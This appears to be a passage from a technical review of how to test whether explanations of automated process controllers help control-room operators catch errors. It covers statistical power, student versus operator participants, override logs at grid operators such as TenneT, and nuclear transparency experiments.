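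Working alone may also change how demanding the job feels. In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*, students who worked alone on a simulated nuclear plant rated their workload at 22 out of 100, while students in an earlier study with crews of three gave an average of 31. The students working alone also had automated procedures, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from working alone.

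### Repeated trials and Bayesian models

Giving each operator several planted faults makes individual scores less noisy. If each person faces k faults, the number needed in each group falls to about

n = 64 · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

where ρ is the share of the variation in single scores that comes from lasting differences between operators. If ρ is 0.4, ten faults per person reduce the requirement from 64 people to about 30. However, even a thousand faults would not reduce it below 26, because extra trials tell the experimenters more about the same people. They also put operators on the alert.

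A common mistake is to count each trial as if it came from a new person. A set of 240 trials from 40 people, six each, provides about as much information as 80 independent trials if the correlation between trials by the same person (ρ) is 0.4.

Bayesian models start with a range of plausible effects, based on earlier evidence, and revise it as results come in. They can also estimate effects for several crews and plants together, so that an extreme result from one small crew carries less weight.

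Suppose 15 operators, each tested in both conditions, improve by 0.6 standard deviations with explanations, with a standard error of 0.23. An analyst who had estimated an effect of about 0.3, give or take 0.3, from earlier studies would revise that estimate to 0.49. If the plant considers any effect above 0.2 worth paying for, the analyst would put the chance of such an effect at 94%. A sceptic who began with an estimate of zero, give or take 0.2, would revise it to 0.26 and put the chance at 65%.

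A manager may find these percentages more useful than a significance test, but with so few operators they depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Analysts should choose those assumptions before seeing the data and report the results for more than one set. No model can correct for volunteers who are keener than their colleagues, crews who told later crews about a test fault, or an explanation that misrepresented the controller. If the earlier evidence came from students, analysts also need a reason to believe that explanations affect operators the same way.

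### Students and operators in the Rancor microworld

Students are cheap to recruit and readily available, and many studies of transparency include no experts. Some of the best evidence on whether students can replace operators comes from Rancor, a simplified nuclear plant simulator from Idaho National Laboratory that runs on a laptop. *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) compared 20 professional operators from South Korean nuclear plants with 20 nuclear engineering students from Chosun University.

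The students trained for about three hours and the operators for about two. Each participant then completed six of ten scenarios in random order. Three were normal operations, such as starting up the reactor, and three were faults, such as a failed feedwater pump. Everyone followed written procedures, and the researchers counted any departure from them as an error.

| Measure | Students | Operators |
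|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 tasks | 9 | 6 |
| Workload rating (higher is heavier) | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Rating of own awareness (SART) | 18.2 | 20.2 |
| Seconds per task, normal operations | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Seconds per task, faults | 4.7 | 3.4 |

Park and colleagues report significant differences in errors, workload and awareness ratings, but their tests probably overstate the evidence. They appear to have treated six runs from each of 40 people as 240 independent data points, because they mark a correlation of only 0.128 as significant, which takes about that many. If 40% of the variation in error rates came from lasting differences between people, the p-value for errors would rise from 0.046 to about 0.25. Even so, the students may well have made more errors.

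Students who reported a heavier workload tended to make more errors, with a correlation of 0.49, while among operators the correlation was only 0.17 and not significant. An explanation that made the work feel easier might therefore reduce students' errors but have little effect on operators'. But the operators may have made too few errors for a correlation to show.

The gap between students and operators may widen on a more realistic simulator. *Comparison of Error Rate Depending on Operator Expertise and Simulator Complexity* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2023; not the team that built the Nanjing trainer) combined results from 36 operators and 36 students. Some used Rancor and others the Compact Nuclear Simulator, which has a more detailed plant model and more complicated screens.

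| Simulator | Students' errors per 1,000 tasks | Operators' errors per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rancor | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Compact Nuclear Simulator | 16.8 | 5.1 |

Students made 1.6 times as many errors as operators on Rancor and 3.3 times as many on the more complex simulator, while the operators' error rate hardly changed between the two simulators. But *Experimental Analysis of the Effects of Simulator Complexity on Human Performance* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2021) had reported significantly more errors on the complex simulator for what seem to be the same 36 operators. The claim that complexity affects only students is therefore uncertain.

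Practice can bring students' error rates and speed closer to those of operators. In *An Experimental Investigation of Students' Learning Effects* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2023), 16 students used Rancor on four occasions about two weeks apart, with four scenarios each time. Their errors fell from 23.6 to 6.7 per 1,000 tasks, close to the operators' 5.9 in the earlier study. Their average time per task fell from 9.2 to 6.5 seconds, still slower than the operators' 4.8. The students rated their own awareness at 28.9 on the first occasion and 33.6 on the last, far above the operators' 20.2. The researchers suggest that the students may have been overconfident.

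The first time they were tested, these 16 students made more than twice as many errors as the students in Park and colleagues' experiment, who came from the same university department. That difference is much larger than the one between students and operators in Park and colleagues' experiment. Describing a sample only as "students" is therefore too vague, and experimenters should report how much practice participants had and how well they performed before the test began.

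### The NRC test facility

At the NRC facility, researchers simplified the simulated control room and modified its procedures so that students could do the work. They aimed to give students the same kind and amount of mental workload as operators experience. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022) call this approach "equal but different" in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*.

Lin and colleagues compared 71 students with 18 expert operators on a touchscreen version of a nuclear control room, and with 30 experts on a traditional one with physical controls. The touchscreen tasks included four steps each of checking the state of instruments, watching readings for changes and operating controls. Students and experts using the touchscreens gave similar ratings on the NASA workload questionnaire and had similar changes in heart rate, brain activity and blood oxygen. On a second questionnaire,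 however, the touchscreen experts reported lower demand on three scales.

The similarities between the groups are weaker evidence than they appear. With 71 people in one group and 18 in the other, a study has slightly less than an even chance of detecting a medium difference. The researchers had also designed the task to produce similar workloads, so the similar workloads show that the design worked but not whether students think about a plant as operators do. The groups differed in age as well as expertise, with the students averaging 20 years old and the touchscreen experts 46.

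A more basic limit is that students lack the knowledge for harder tasks, which is why Hughes and colleagues restricted them to tasks that depend on rules and practised skills. Deciding that a controller is wrong is often one of the harder tasks, as the example of the misreading pressure-drop transmitter shows. The Rancor comparisons have the same gap because they tested whether people followed procedures correctly, which is a different skill from deciding to overrule an automated system.

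### The refinery simulator

There is less evidence from outside the nuclear industry. Koffskey (2014), in a master's thesis at Louisiana State University, tracked the eyes of three expert control room operators and six students while they monitored and corrected a simulated crude oil refining process. Participants used displays with black or grey backgrounds, with and without active alarms. The main statistical test showed no significant effect of expertise on where, how often or how long people looked.

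With groups of three and six, however, a simple comparison could reliably detect only a difference of more than two standard deviations. A separate analysis found that the experts spent a larger share of their time watching the controller for crude temperature and flow, which was critical to the process. One would expect this of experts, but three people are too few to establish it.

### When to use students

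For an experiment on explanations, whether an explanation helps students and operators equally matters more than whether the two groups perform equally well. Students might catch 40% of faults without explanations and 55% with them, while operators catch 60% and 75%. The students would perform much worse but still give the right estimate of the benefit, 15 percentage points. None of the Rancor, NRC or refinery comparisons tested whether the benefit is equal, because none gave explanations to only some participants.

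Testing whether explanations help students as much as operators would take almost twice as many operators as measuring the benefit to operators directly. Detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations between the two benefits needs about 126 people in each of four groups (students and operators, each with and without explanations). That requires 252 operators, compared with 128 for the direct measurement.

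Students are more useful for preparing a study. Ulrich describes developing a display for diverting steam from a nuclear plant to a nearby chemical process. Licensed operators advised on an early version, and students tried it on Rancor. Operators then tested the improved design on a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant and control room. The students and operators reported similar usability problems.

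The same order would work for explanations. Students can find confusing words, unreadable graphs and badly written test questions, and they can help estimate how much scores vary. They can't show whether someone who knows the plant makes better decisions with the explanation, so researchers can save the operators' limited time for that question.

### How realistic the simulator must be

A simulator can be realistic in some respects and crude in others. *Touchscreen Ergonomic Considerations* (Dickerson and Hughes Green, 2025) reproduces NRC guidance that lists separate aspects of realism, including how the controls look, how they function, whether the displayed data are accurate, and whether readings change at the right speed.

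An experiment on explanations depends most on realistic data and timing. If the simulated column responds in two minutes and the real one takes 30, operators learn about a mistaken move much sooner than they would at work, so an early warning loses most of its value. The physical appearance of the panels matters less for a comprehension test, which operators can take on a laptop.

When experimenters time overrides, a delay caused by a badly placed button could be mistaken for slow judgement. Dickerson and Hughes Green found that both students and former operators sometimes had to repeat an action on a touchscreen before it registered, especially near the top and bottom of the screen. If an operator first tries to take over after 110 seconds and succeeds on the third attempt at 118, the simulator's log should record both times.

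Absolute error rates on a simple simulator also predict error rates in a real plant poorly. According to Ulrich, participants in the South Korean validation study made significantly more errors on Rancor than operators had made in earlier studies on full-scope simulators, and a larger share of their errors were wrong actions rather than omissions. Differences between conditions may carry over better, but experimenters should check that with at least a few operators on a full-scope simulator.

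### How expertise changes the test

Experienced operators may do so well without explanations that they have little room to improve, which researchers call a ceiling effect. If they already catch 95% of the planted faults, even a perfect explanation can add only five percentage points. Improvement is even harder to detect by counting ordinary errors. The operators on Rancor made about six errors per 1,000 tasks, so detecting an explanation that halved this rate would take nearly 8,000 tasks in each group, even if the tasks were independent.

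Experimenters need harder faults for operators than for students, such as a slow drift rather than a sudden jump. A pilot test with a few operators can show whether they catch roughly half to three-quarters of the faults. Including several levels of difficulty is safer than guessing the right one. Koffskey, Ikuma and Harvey (2013), in *Performance metrics for evaluating petro-chemical control room displays*, tested operators on a simulated crude refining unit at three levels of workload. The operators became slower as the workload rose, and they were slower and less accurate on a deliberately poor display than on a good one.

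Operators also have established routines. Eye tracking in Park and colleagues' experiment showed that operators concentrated on the core temperature during normal operations, while students often looked at the control rods and power controls as well. Such habits are efficient, but they can lead operators to ignore a new explanation, as most of the Swedish mining and pulp operators did.

Practice sessions with the explanation are useful, provided the comparison group practises with the controller for just as long. Experimenters should keep the operators' normal screens where possible. In an unfamiliar microworld, operators can't use some of the routines that make them experts, so the study measures how quickly they learn a new simulator.

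Suspicion is harder to remove, because operators go to simulators to practise emergencies and many will expect a failure from the start. They may check every gauge against its neighbour, which they would not do on a quiet night shift, and catch the fault with or without an explanation. Students have not practised emergencies on simulators, so the same scenario may surprise them more.

The best remedy is the long, reliable session already recommended for override tests, with some sessions that contain no fault. Afterwards, the experimenters can ask each operator when they began to expect one. But if each four-hour session contains a single fault, two groups of 64 operators occupy the simulator for 64 eight-hour days and produce only 128 responses. A plant that can't spare that much time can run shorter sessions with more faults, as long as the experimenters state that the results come from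 operators who were expecting faults.

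## Measuring effects in a running plant

After installation, operators see the explanations on ordinary shifts, when the controller has worked for weeks and they don't suspect a test. That suspicion spoils many simulator sessions. But experimenters can't safely introduce faults into a live process, so they have to wait for the controller to make errors and work out afterwards what the operators should have done.

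### GridOptions

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses an AI-based decision aid called GridOptions in its control room. The tool helps operators prevent congestion, which occurs when a line would have to carry more power than it safely can. Operators can often relieve a line by changing the connections inside substations to reroute power.

*GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which covered nine substations. The tool forecasts the next day's flows with everything working and with any one component out of service. It then looks for switching strategies that keep the lines within limits without too many operations. Relatively simple strategies often cut the calculated loading of congested lines by 10–20%. TenneT began with a fixed shortlist of strategies, to be revised perhaps monthly after discussion with operators, because new strategies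 every day would have taken too long to compute and given operators too much unfamiliar material.

Operators compare the strategies GridOptions recommends in a table and choose one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes this side-by-side view of advantages and disadvantages as an aid to explainability. GridOptions never switches anything itself, so operators override it by declining its advice.

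### Logs of overrides, running time and alarms

An override log should record who took over, when, which version of the controller was running, and what explanation was on the screen. Overrides are easy to count, but the count is hard to interpret. In this invented example, a unit's overrides fall from 45 to 25 a year after the plant adds explanations, for one of three reasons.

| | Controller errors that needed an override | Caught | Needless overrides | Total overrides |
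|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before explanations | 8 | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| After: the controller improved | 3 | 2 | 23 | 25 |
| After: operators judged it better | 8 | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| After: operators trusted it too much or paid less attention | 8 | 2 | 23 | 25 |

The controller's version history and forecast errors help to identify the first case. Excessive trust and inattention are harder to tell apart. An operator who opened the trends for both column gauges and left the feed cut in place had probably considered it, while one who opened nothing may never have noticed it. Even that inference is shaky, because operators may skip information they already know. TenneT's operators sometimes skipped the drawings of the exact switching actions for this reason, which would look the same as carelessness in a log.

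The share of time the controller is switched on is a rough sign of whether operators accept it. This share should exclude shutdowns and other periods when the controller was never meant to run. Experimenters should also record how long each valve was free to move, because an operator can leave the controller on but set the feed valve's limits so tightly that the valve can't move. A high share can also mean that operators failed to intervene when they should have. At Nanjing, the share would have risen the longer operators left MPC running on the false reading.

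A third measure is the share of necessary takeovers that come before the first alarm. If explanations help operators notice errors, this share should rise. It will also rise if someone relaxes the alarm limits, so the experimenters have to keep the limits fixed or calculate when the alarm would have sounded under the old limits.

The order of events in a log can also mislead. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis based partly on observation at TenneT, describes an operator who saw the loading on part of the grid reach 110%, although the forecast had shown no congestion. The operator prepared a backup plan and waited, then began testing switching options when the loading reached 120% and alarms sounded. A researcher reading only the log might conclude that the alarm had alerted the operator, who had already been watching the problem.

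Waiting can be the right decision. Koster reports that congestion sometimes clears by itself when electricity prices or the weather change, so an operator who declines GridOptions' advice and does nothing may have chosen to wait after checking the price forecast.

### Questions at shift handover

Logs record actions, so experimenters need another way to find out what operators know. Shift handover is a convenient moment, because the outgoing operator already has to describe the state of the plant. Two or three short questions take about a minute:

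- Which limit has held back the feed for most of the last hour?
- Is there a reading you would not rely on tonight?
- If the feed composition stays the same, what will the controller do with the feed valve in the next hour?

The operator should answer before briefing the next crew and without looking at the screens. The experimenters mark the first answer against the controller's log, the second against later instrument checks, and the third against a simulation started from the plant's state at handover. The questions should change from day to day, or operators will look up the answers before the shift ends.

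Experimenters learn little about the middle of a night shift from answers given at handover. Operators are also most likely to skip the questions when the plant is disturbed, so experimenters have to count the skipped sets of questions in each group. Access can be limited too. Koster watched a handover at TenneT but could not film or photograph in the control room, and asked questions only in quiet moments. In some plants, experimenters may be able to use nothing more than a paper card.

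### Reviewing whether each override was right

For each override, process experts can replay what the operator could see and judge whether the operator should have stepped in. They should not know whether the operator had explanations or how the event ended, because the same override looks wiser if a shutdown followed than if nothing went wrong. Two experts should judge each case separately and be able to answer "cannot tell".

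Engineers cannot observe what the controller would have done without the override, but they can estimate it by loading the plant's recorded state into a simulator and letting the controller continue. The estimate is only as accurate as the simulator. They also need to judge separately whether the override was necessary and whether it was reasonable on the evidence available. Suppose an operator puts the feed valve back to 60% to meet a production target, and a technician later finds that the pressure-drop transmitter reads 3 mbar too high. The override was right only by luck, because the operator made it for a different reason. Asking operators to pick a reason from a short menu at the time of the override would help to identify such cases, although busy operators may just pick the first item.

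Reviewing only the overrides leaves out every error that operators missed. Random checks rarely find these errors. If a unit has one error per 1,000 hours and each lasts an hour, a review of 100 random hours has about a 10% chance of including one. Searching for evidence that arrived later, such as recalibrations, laboratory results and off-specification product, is more efficient. The search should be equally thorough for crews with and without explanations. It will still miss errors that did no visible harm.

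Some control rooms already do part of this work. Swissgrid (2026), which runs the Swiss transmission grid, describes an AI tool that decides how much control energy the grid needs and activates it automatically. Operators regularly check and categorise the results. These checks could supply the data for an override study if operators used fixed categories and a second person checked a sample. For GridOptions, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues suggest re-evaluating strategies afterwards with real-time grid data, because the forecasts behind them are usually flawed. This would provide a standard for judging operators' choices that does not depend on anyone's opinion.

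### Silent running

Engineers can first run a new controller silently, so that it calculates moves while operators or the old controller continue to run the plant. This exposes obvious mistakes without risk, but it can't show how the controller would respond to the results of its own moves, because those moves aren't carried out.

The explanation software can have its own silent period after the controller goes live. It writes an explanation for every move the controller makes, but only the engineers see it. They can check the explanations against reruns of the controller, measure delays during real upsets and see what the software writes when a sensor fails. Meanwhile, the override logs and handover questions provide a baseline. If a silent explanation reveals a dangerous error, the engineers have to tell the operators and should mark the event in the baseline.

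*Towards trustworthy artificial intelligence in grid control* (2026) proposes a similar sequence for power systems: requirement specifications, offline development, then supervised online operation, with criteria for moving from one stage to the next. A plant might require that 95% of the explanations written during upsets pass the faithfulness check and appear before the controller's next move. It should set the figure before looking at the results.

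### Introducing explanations crew by crew

If every crew gets the explanations on the same day, experimenters can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effects of changes in season, feedstock or controller settings. If one crew starts every two months, in random order, experimenters can compare crews that have the explanations with crews still waiting. This is a simple form of the staggered designs described earlier.

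Five crews can start in 120 orders. If explanations made no difference, the chance that the real order would fit the results best would be under 1%. A rollout to five crews can therefore produce statistically convincing evidence if the effect is large and the measure isn't too noisy.

Each crew inherits the unit in the condition the previous crew left it. A crew with explanations may come to distrust a transmitter, tell the next crew and leave a changed limit in place. The next crew then benefits from explanations it never saw, which makes the explanations look less useful than they are. Experimenters can count each error towards the crew on duty when it began and separately report errors that lasted through a handover. Operators also swap shifts, so the display should depend on who has logged in, and the log should record who was actually at the desk.

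### Waiting for rare errors

The most direct measure of success is the share of controller errors that operators override correctly. Comparing this share with and without explanations gives the explanations' behavioural value, which *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines as the average difference in people's decision accuracy between the two conditions.

Suppose a controller needs overriding once per 1,000 hours and the unit runs 8,000 hours a year. That makes eight events a year. The number of events needed in each condition is

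n = [1.96·√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct overrides without and with explanations, and p is their average. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 are the same as in the earlier formula for group sizes. For a rise from 60% to 80%, the numerator is about 3.25 and the denominator is 0.04, so n is 82 events per condition. The two conditions together need 164 events, which would take about 20 years to collect on one unit.

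| Rise in correct overrides | Events per condition | Unit-years in total |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 90% | 32 | 8 |
| 60% to 80% | 82 | 20.5 |
| 60% to 70% | 356 | 89 |

Four identical units could collect 164 events in about five years, by which time the company may well have replaced the controller or the explanation software. The formula also treats every event as independent. If each crew stays in one condition and contributes eight events, and results within a crew correlate at 0.1, the requirement grows by a factor of 1.7, to about 280 events.

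Needless overrides are a more practical target because they are more common. The time needed in each condition, in unit-years, is roughly

t = 7.84 · (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the yearly rates without and with explanations, and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². If explanations halve the rate from 40 a year to 20, t is about 1.2, so one unit could detect the change in under two and a half years and four units in about seven months. These figures assume that overrides occur independently, and a bad week with a sticking valve can produce a cluster. A fall in needless overrides is also good news only if operators still catch the real errors, which the live data can't establish in that time.

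Operators can use GridOptions every day, but studying whether they reject its bad advice could still take many years. Suppose there are 100 congested days a year and its leading strategy turns out badly on ten of them. A study of all the operators' choices would reach 164 cases in about 20 months, while a study of whether they reject bad advice would need more than 16 years to reach the same number.

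### Simulator drills

Drills can test how operators respond to errors that are too rare to study live. If each of a unit's 15 operators faces two planted faults a year during normal training, there will be 30 responses a year instead of eight. Four such units would produce 164 responses in about 16 months, although repeat responses from the same person add less information. Operators should keep the display they use at work, so that the drills test the explanations after months of ordinary use.

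Real controller errors make good drills. When trainers find one in the log that a crew missed, they can load the recorded plant state into the simulator and give the same problem to operators who were off duty at the time and have not heard about it. The drills also need ordinary periods in which the controller is right.

Comparing those ordinary periods with the live log shows how differently operators behave in training and at work. If they override correct moves once every two hours in the simulator but once every 200 hours in the plant, drill results will overestimate how many errors operators catch at work. The difference between crews with and without explanations may still be useful, but it could also change when operators are less alert.

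### What the GridOptions and AI4REALNET reports measured

None of the 2025 and 2026 reports on GridOptions discussed here measures the effect of explanations. The closest is *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion* (2025), in which Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested all eight of the tool's users individually in the control room. These senior operators each worked through 11 small tasks. Four needed no help, two asked a question near the end and two needed help more often. The average score was 90 out of 100, and the score on a questionnaire about trust and acceptance was 69.2.

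Three operators then used the tool freely on a few broader tasks. They rated its usability at 91.7 out of 100 and its workload at zero, but the researchers had chosen two of them for their excellent results in the first round. Testing the entire user group is a strength for a workplace study, but nobody worked without the comparison table, and the researchers note that the AI never offered a poor solution. The results show that operators could navigate the tool, but the study did not test whether its information helps them reject bad advice.

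Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, still describe GridOptions as one-way assistance. They propose screens, to be tested in future, on which operators could set constraints, request new calculations and get an alert when a plan stops working. Leyli-abadi and colleagues likewise want evidence that GridOptions is reliable before it takes on a more active role.

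GridOptions is one of the test cases of AI4REALNET, a European project of about €4 million on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report for the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios, and procedures for assessing workload, trust and user experience, but gives no results from operators. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* plans two validation campaigns in realistic digital environments. These campaigns could include planted errors and comparison groups, which aren't possible in a live control room.

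The project runs until March 2027, so such results may still appear. According to *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026), the project's components include an explainability dashboard and software that predicts when an AI agent will fail, with integration at RTE, the French grid operator, planned for April 2026. Comparing operators with and without that dashboard, including some cases where the agent fails, would provide the missing measurement.

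## What the experiments have found

The best evidence comes from licensed nuclear operators in full-scope simulators. They handled upsets better when displays showed what small, local pieces of automation were doing. Displays about automation that ran the whole plant produced no measurable improvement, and operators who had them noticed fewer problems. None of this automation was AI, so the results are only indirect evidence about explanations of a learned controller.

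### Displays for local automation

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested whether operators work better when they can see what automation is doing. Two dealt with automation that acts on individual parts of a plant. This automation included interlocks that block unsafe actions, controllers that hold a value such as temperature, protections that keep values within safe bounds, and programs that switch groups of components on or off in sequence.

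The transparent displays showed this automatic activity next to the relevant component. Further screens let operators follow controllers and programs in detail, and verbal messages described what the automation was doing. Van de Merwe and colleagues report in their review of transparency experiments that operators with this information responded faster to minor and major upsets. They also detected more process deviations, reached more of their goals (such as completing every step of a start-up sequence) and rated their tasks as less complex.

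Operators' ratings of their own awareness (SART) did not improve when messages identified only the failed equipment. In the second experiment, ratings were higher when messages also gave the cause of the failure than when they left it out or when there were no messages. This is the closest these experiments came to comparing an explanation with a status report. But SART may measure confidence more than awareness, and an operator who is told the cause no longer has to work it out. Such messages also require software that can identify the cause, which the controller at the Nanjing gas plant could not do.

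An earlier paper suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the design of the display. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) describes two experiments at the Halden Reactor Project, probably the same two. Licensed operators dealt with two types of automation malfunction, using either an interface that reported the automation's activity in graphics and words or one that left them to infer it. The interface made no clear difference to how well operators and automation performed together in the first experiment, but the results showed what needed changing, and it made a clear difference in the second.

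Skraaning and Jamieson, by contrast, count both experiments as support for transparency. If the experiments are the same, the change in conclusion could come from different outcome measures or a later analysis. Halden reanalysed its simulator experiments from 1997 to 2010, according to Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*. Either way, a team that tried only one version of a display and found no effect would have little reason to conclude that explanations don't work.

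### Displays for plant-wide automation

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes the third experiment, which dates from 2009. The automation carried out the procedures for taking a reactor from a cold start to 50% power and did basic monitoring for process deviations while the plant's systems were working normally. Operators helped when a system failed. They had never before worked with automation that took active control of a whole plant.

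Some operators had to judge the automation's progress from the plant's readings. Others had two extra displays, which showed the current part of the sequence, any alerts, upcoming actions, and a record of past and current activity. The extra displays made no difference to workload, to whether operators achieved their goals, or to how well they thought they had done. They also made no difference to scores on the Process Overview Measure, a set of questions about the behaviour of plant parameters.

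Operators with the extra displays detected fewer process deviations and made fewer checks of system information. The drop in checks could be harmless if the displays already gave operators the information they needed, but the drop in detection is harder to dismiss. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) cites the experiment as a case in which showing the workings of automation overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks.

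### Why the nuclear results differ

Separate screens may be one reason detection fell. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not watch the plant and the automation at once, and that the extra displays drew their attention. This explanation is incomplete, because the displays for local automation also included some dedicated screens, although those operators could still see most of what they needed beside the component itself.

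The type of automation also differed. An indicator beside a valve covers only that valve, whereas a start-up sequence involves much of the plant and takes longer to follow. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending the transparency principle to automation that takes over procedures. But the operators were new to this automation, so practice might have changed the result.

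Different awareness measures could explain part of the contrast. The experiments on local automation used SART, while the 2009 experiment used questions with checkable answers, so their awareness results aren't comparable. But the change of awareness test can't explain why detection rose with displays of local automation and fell with displays of plant-wide automation.

The 2009 experiment, which Jamieson and Skraaning call "complicated", varied the staffing of several reactor units, the overview displays and scenario complexity as well as transparency. If the extra displays helped in simple scenarios and hurt in complex ones, an average over both could show no effect.

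The results may also differ because the failures were in different places. In the 2002 paper, the automation itself malfunctioned, which a display of its activity is well suited to reveal. In 2009, operators mainly had to support the automation when plant systems failed. A panel about the automation does little to help an operator notice a failed pump, and reading it takes time away from the pump's own readings.

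An experiment on the distillation column could test whether operators miss faults because the explanation is on a separate screen or because the automation is broader. Half the operators would see the controller's reason for a feed cut beside the valve, and half would see the same words on another screen. Each would supervise both a single control loop and model predictive control (MPC), with some faults in the automation and others in the plant. If separate screens were the cause, operators would miss more faults with the second screen under both kinds of control. If the breadth of the automation were the cause, they would miss more faults under MPC wherever the words appeared.

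Halden has since moved to small studies in which one operator supervises a simulated small modular reactor. Skraaning separates elementary automation failures, such as a programming error or a loss of power, from systemic ones. In a systemic failure, the automation may work as built but receive false sensor data, conflict with another automatic system or hide a failed component. The Nanjing accident was systemic because the controller responded as designed to a false reading. The new studies are meant to show how such failures affect operators and what helps them cope. They could provide more evidence about explanations than the 2009 experiment did.

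### How much awareness automation takes away

An explanation can restore only the awareness that operators have lost, so the size of that loss matters. The Idaho microworld experiment by Le Blanc and colleagues provides some figures for it, though the experiment compared levels of automation and did not test explanations.

The participants were 16 laboratory employees, four of whom had worked as process operators. Each spent about ten hours on the study and first had to run the simulated chemical plant for ten minutes without a shutdown. They then used all four levels of automation. At the intermediate level, the software proposed an action and estimated the time left, and participants accepted or ignored the proposal. At the adaptable level, participants chose which sections of the plant to hand over.

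A typical participant faced 32 changes in production and 32 pump faults. For each change, the table shows the total time that any reading was out of range during the minute before, the minute of the changeover and the minute after. For each fault, it covers only the minute after.

| Level of automation | Seconds out of range per production change | Seconds out of range per fault | Shutdowns per fault |
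|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 24.5 | 5.8 | 0.06 |
| Intermediate | 16.6 | 7.0 | 0.06 |
| Adaptable | 9.4 | 11.9 | 0.11 |
| Automatic | 5.5 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

Compared with manual control, full automation reduced time out of range by 19 seconds at each production change but increased it by about 11 seconds at each fault. It therefore reduced total time out of range unless faults outnumbered changes by more than about 1.7 to one. Nine shutdowns occurred around production changes under manual control and one under full automation, in roughly 127 changes each. But if faults were as frequent as changes, the two would have caused almost the same total number of shutdowns.

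The level of automation had a tiny effect on awareness. Participants averaged 5.81 out of 6 under manual control and 5.73 under full automation when asked during freezes about events in the previous three minutes. They did slightly worse under manual control when asked which readings were out of range at that moment, but Le Blanc and colleagues note that this may have been a harder question for people whose process was less stable. Both sets of scores were so near the maximum that the test could hardly have detected a benefit from explanations.

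Participants also kept improving during testing. The average time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth, a drop almost as large as the difference between manual and automatic control. An explanation that everyone first saw on the last day could look effective because of this improvement alone.

Experiments on larger nuclear simulators have not clearly reproduced this pattern of better routine work and worse handling of faults. Jamieson and Skraaning report that in a French study from 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on failure handling, awareness or workload. The participants were mostly engineers. The statistics are consistent with a sample of only about six people, or 13 if each worked at a single level of automation, so the study could easily have missed a real decline in performance.

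Jamieson and Skraaning also searched the 2009 experiment for signs that operators had lost touch with the plant, or were "out of the loop". They screened awareness scores, task performance, videos, simulator logs, interviews and the judgements of a process expert, who pressed a button when a crew seemed out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which operators were in the loop. After experts examined the 17 cases, the two researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

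These findings are another reason to include a group that runs the plant manually. Without one, experimenters can't tell whether an explanation failed to restore operators' awareness or the operators had lost none. The findings don't show that reliable automation is harmless, because operators in a simulator expect trouble.

### Displays that explain the process

Evidence from the petrochemical industry is about explaining the plant rather than its controller. In *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, Jamieson (2007) had professional operators monitor, diagnose and respond to several types of event in an industrial process simulator. Some used the plant's existing displays, and others used an ecological interface built from an analysis of how the process works. A third version combined the ecological interface with information from an analysis of the operators' tasks.

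Operators with either new interface finished the trials faster and took fewer control actions than those with the existing displays. Only those with the combined version also diagnosed faults better and earned higher performance scores. Knowing how the process works seems to have helped operators act efficiently, while better diagnosis came with information organised around their tasks.

The same may be true of explanations. An explanation of the feed cut could correctly describe how the controller optimises, or it could support the operator's next task by identifying the two gauges that would confirm the pressure drop. A researcher could test these separately and together, as Jamieson did with the displays. In an override study, though, fewer control actions would be an ambiguous result, because an operator could take fewer by leaving a faulty controller alone.

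*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, a full-scope simulator study by Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, also found signs that ecological displays gave licensed nuclear operators a marked advantage. Both studies suggest that showing operators the process plainly is a serious alternative to explaining the controller. If operators override a controller correctly because they can see that the column isn't flooding, they may never need to know why the controller responded as if it were.

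### Ship navigators and the time to understand

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, tested displays that come closer to the explanations an autonomous controller might give. In it, 34 ship navigators interpreted the displays of a system that steers to avoid collisions and groundings. The study used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. It also used four levels of transparency, which varied how much the display showed about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

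The navigators' awareness improved with transparency, and their workload did not rise. Heavy traffic generally reduced awareness, but with enough transparency, traffic no longer reduced their understanding of the system's reasoning. This is encouraging for control rooms, where operators most need help during upsets. Part of the gain could still come from reading answers off the display, if the test covered reasons that the display had just given.

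When the display included the system's reasoning, the navigators took longer to understand its decisions and plans. This delay matters more in faster processes. If the reasons take an extra 20 seconds to read after a sudden fault, a plant variable with a time constant of ten minutes would make about 3% of its eventual change in that time, while one with a time constant of one minute would make 28%. The delay would do little harm with the slower variable but might be too long with the faster one.

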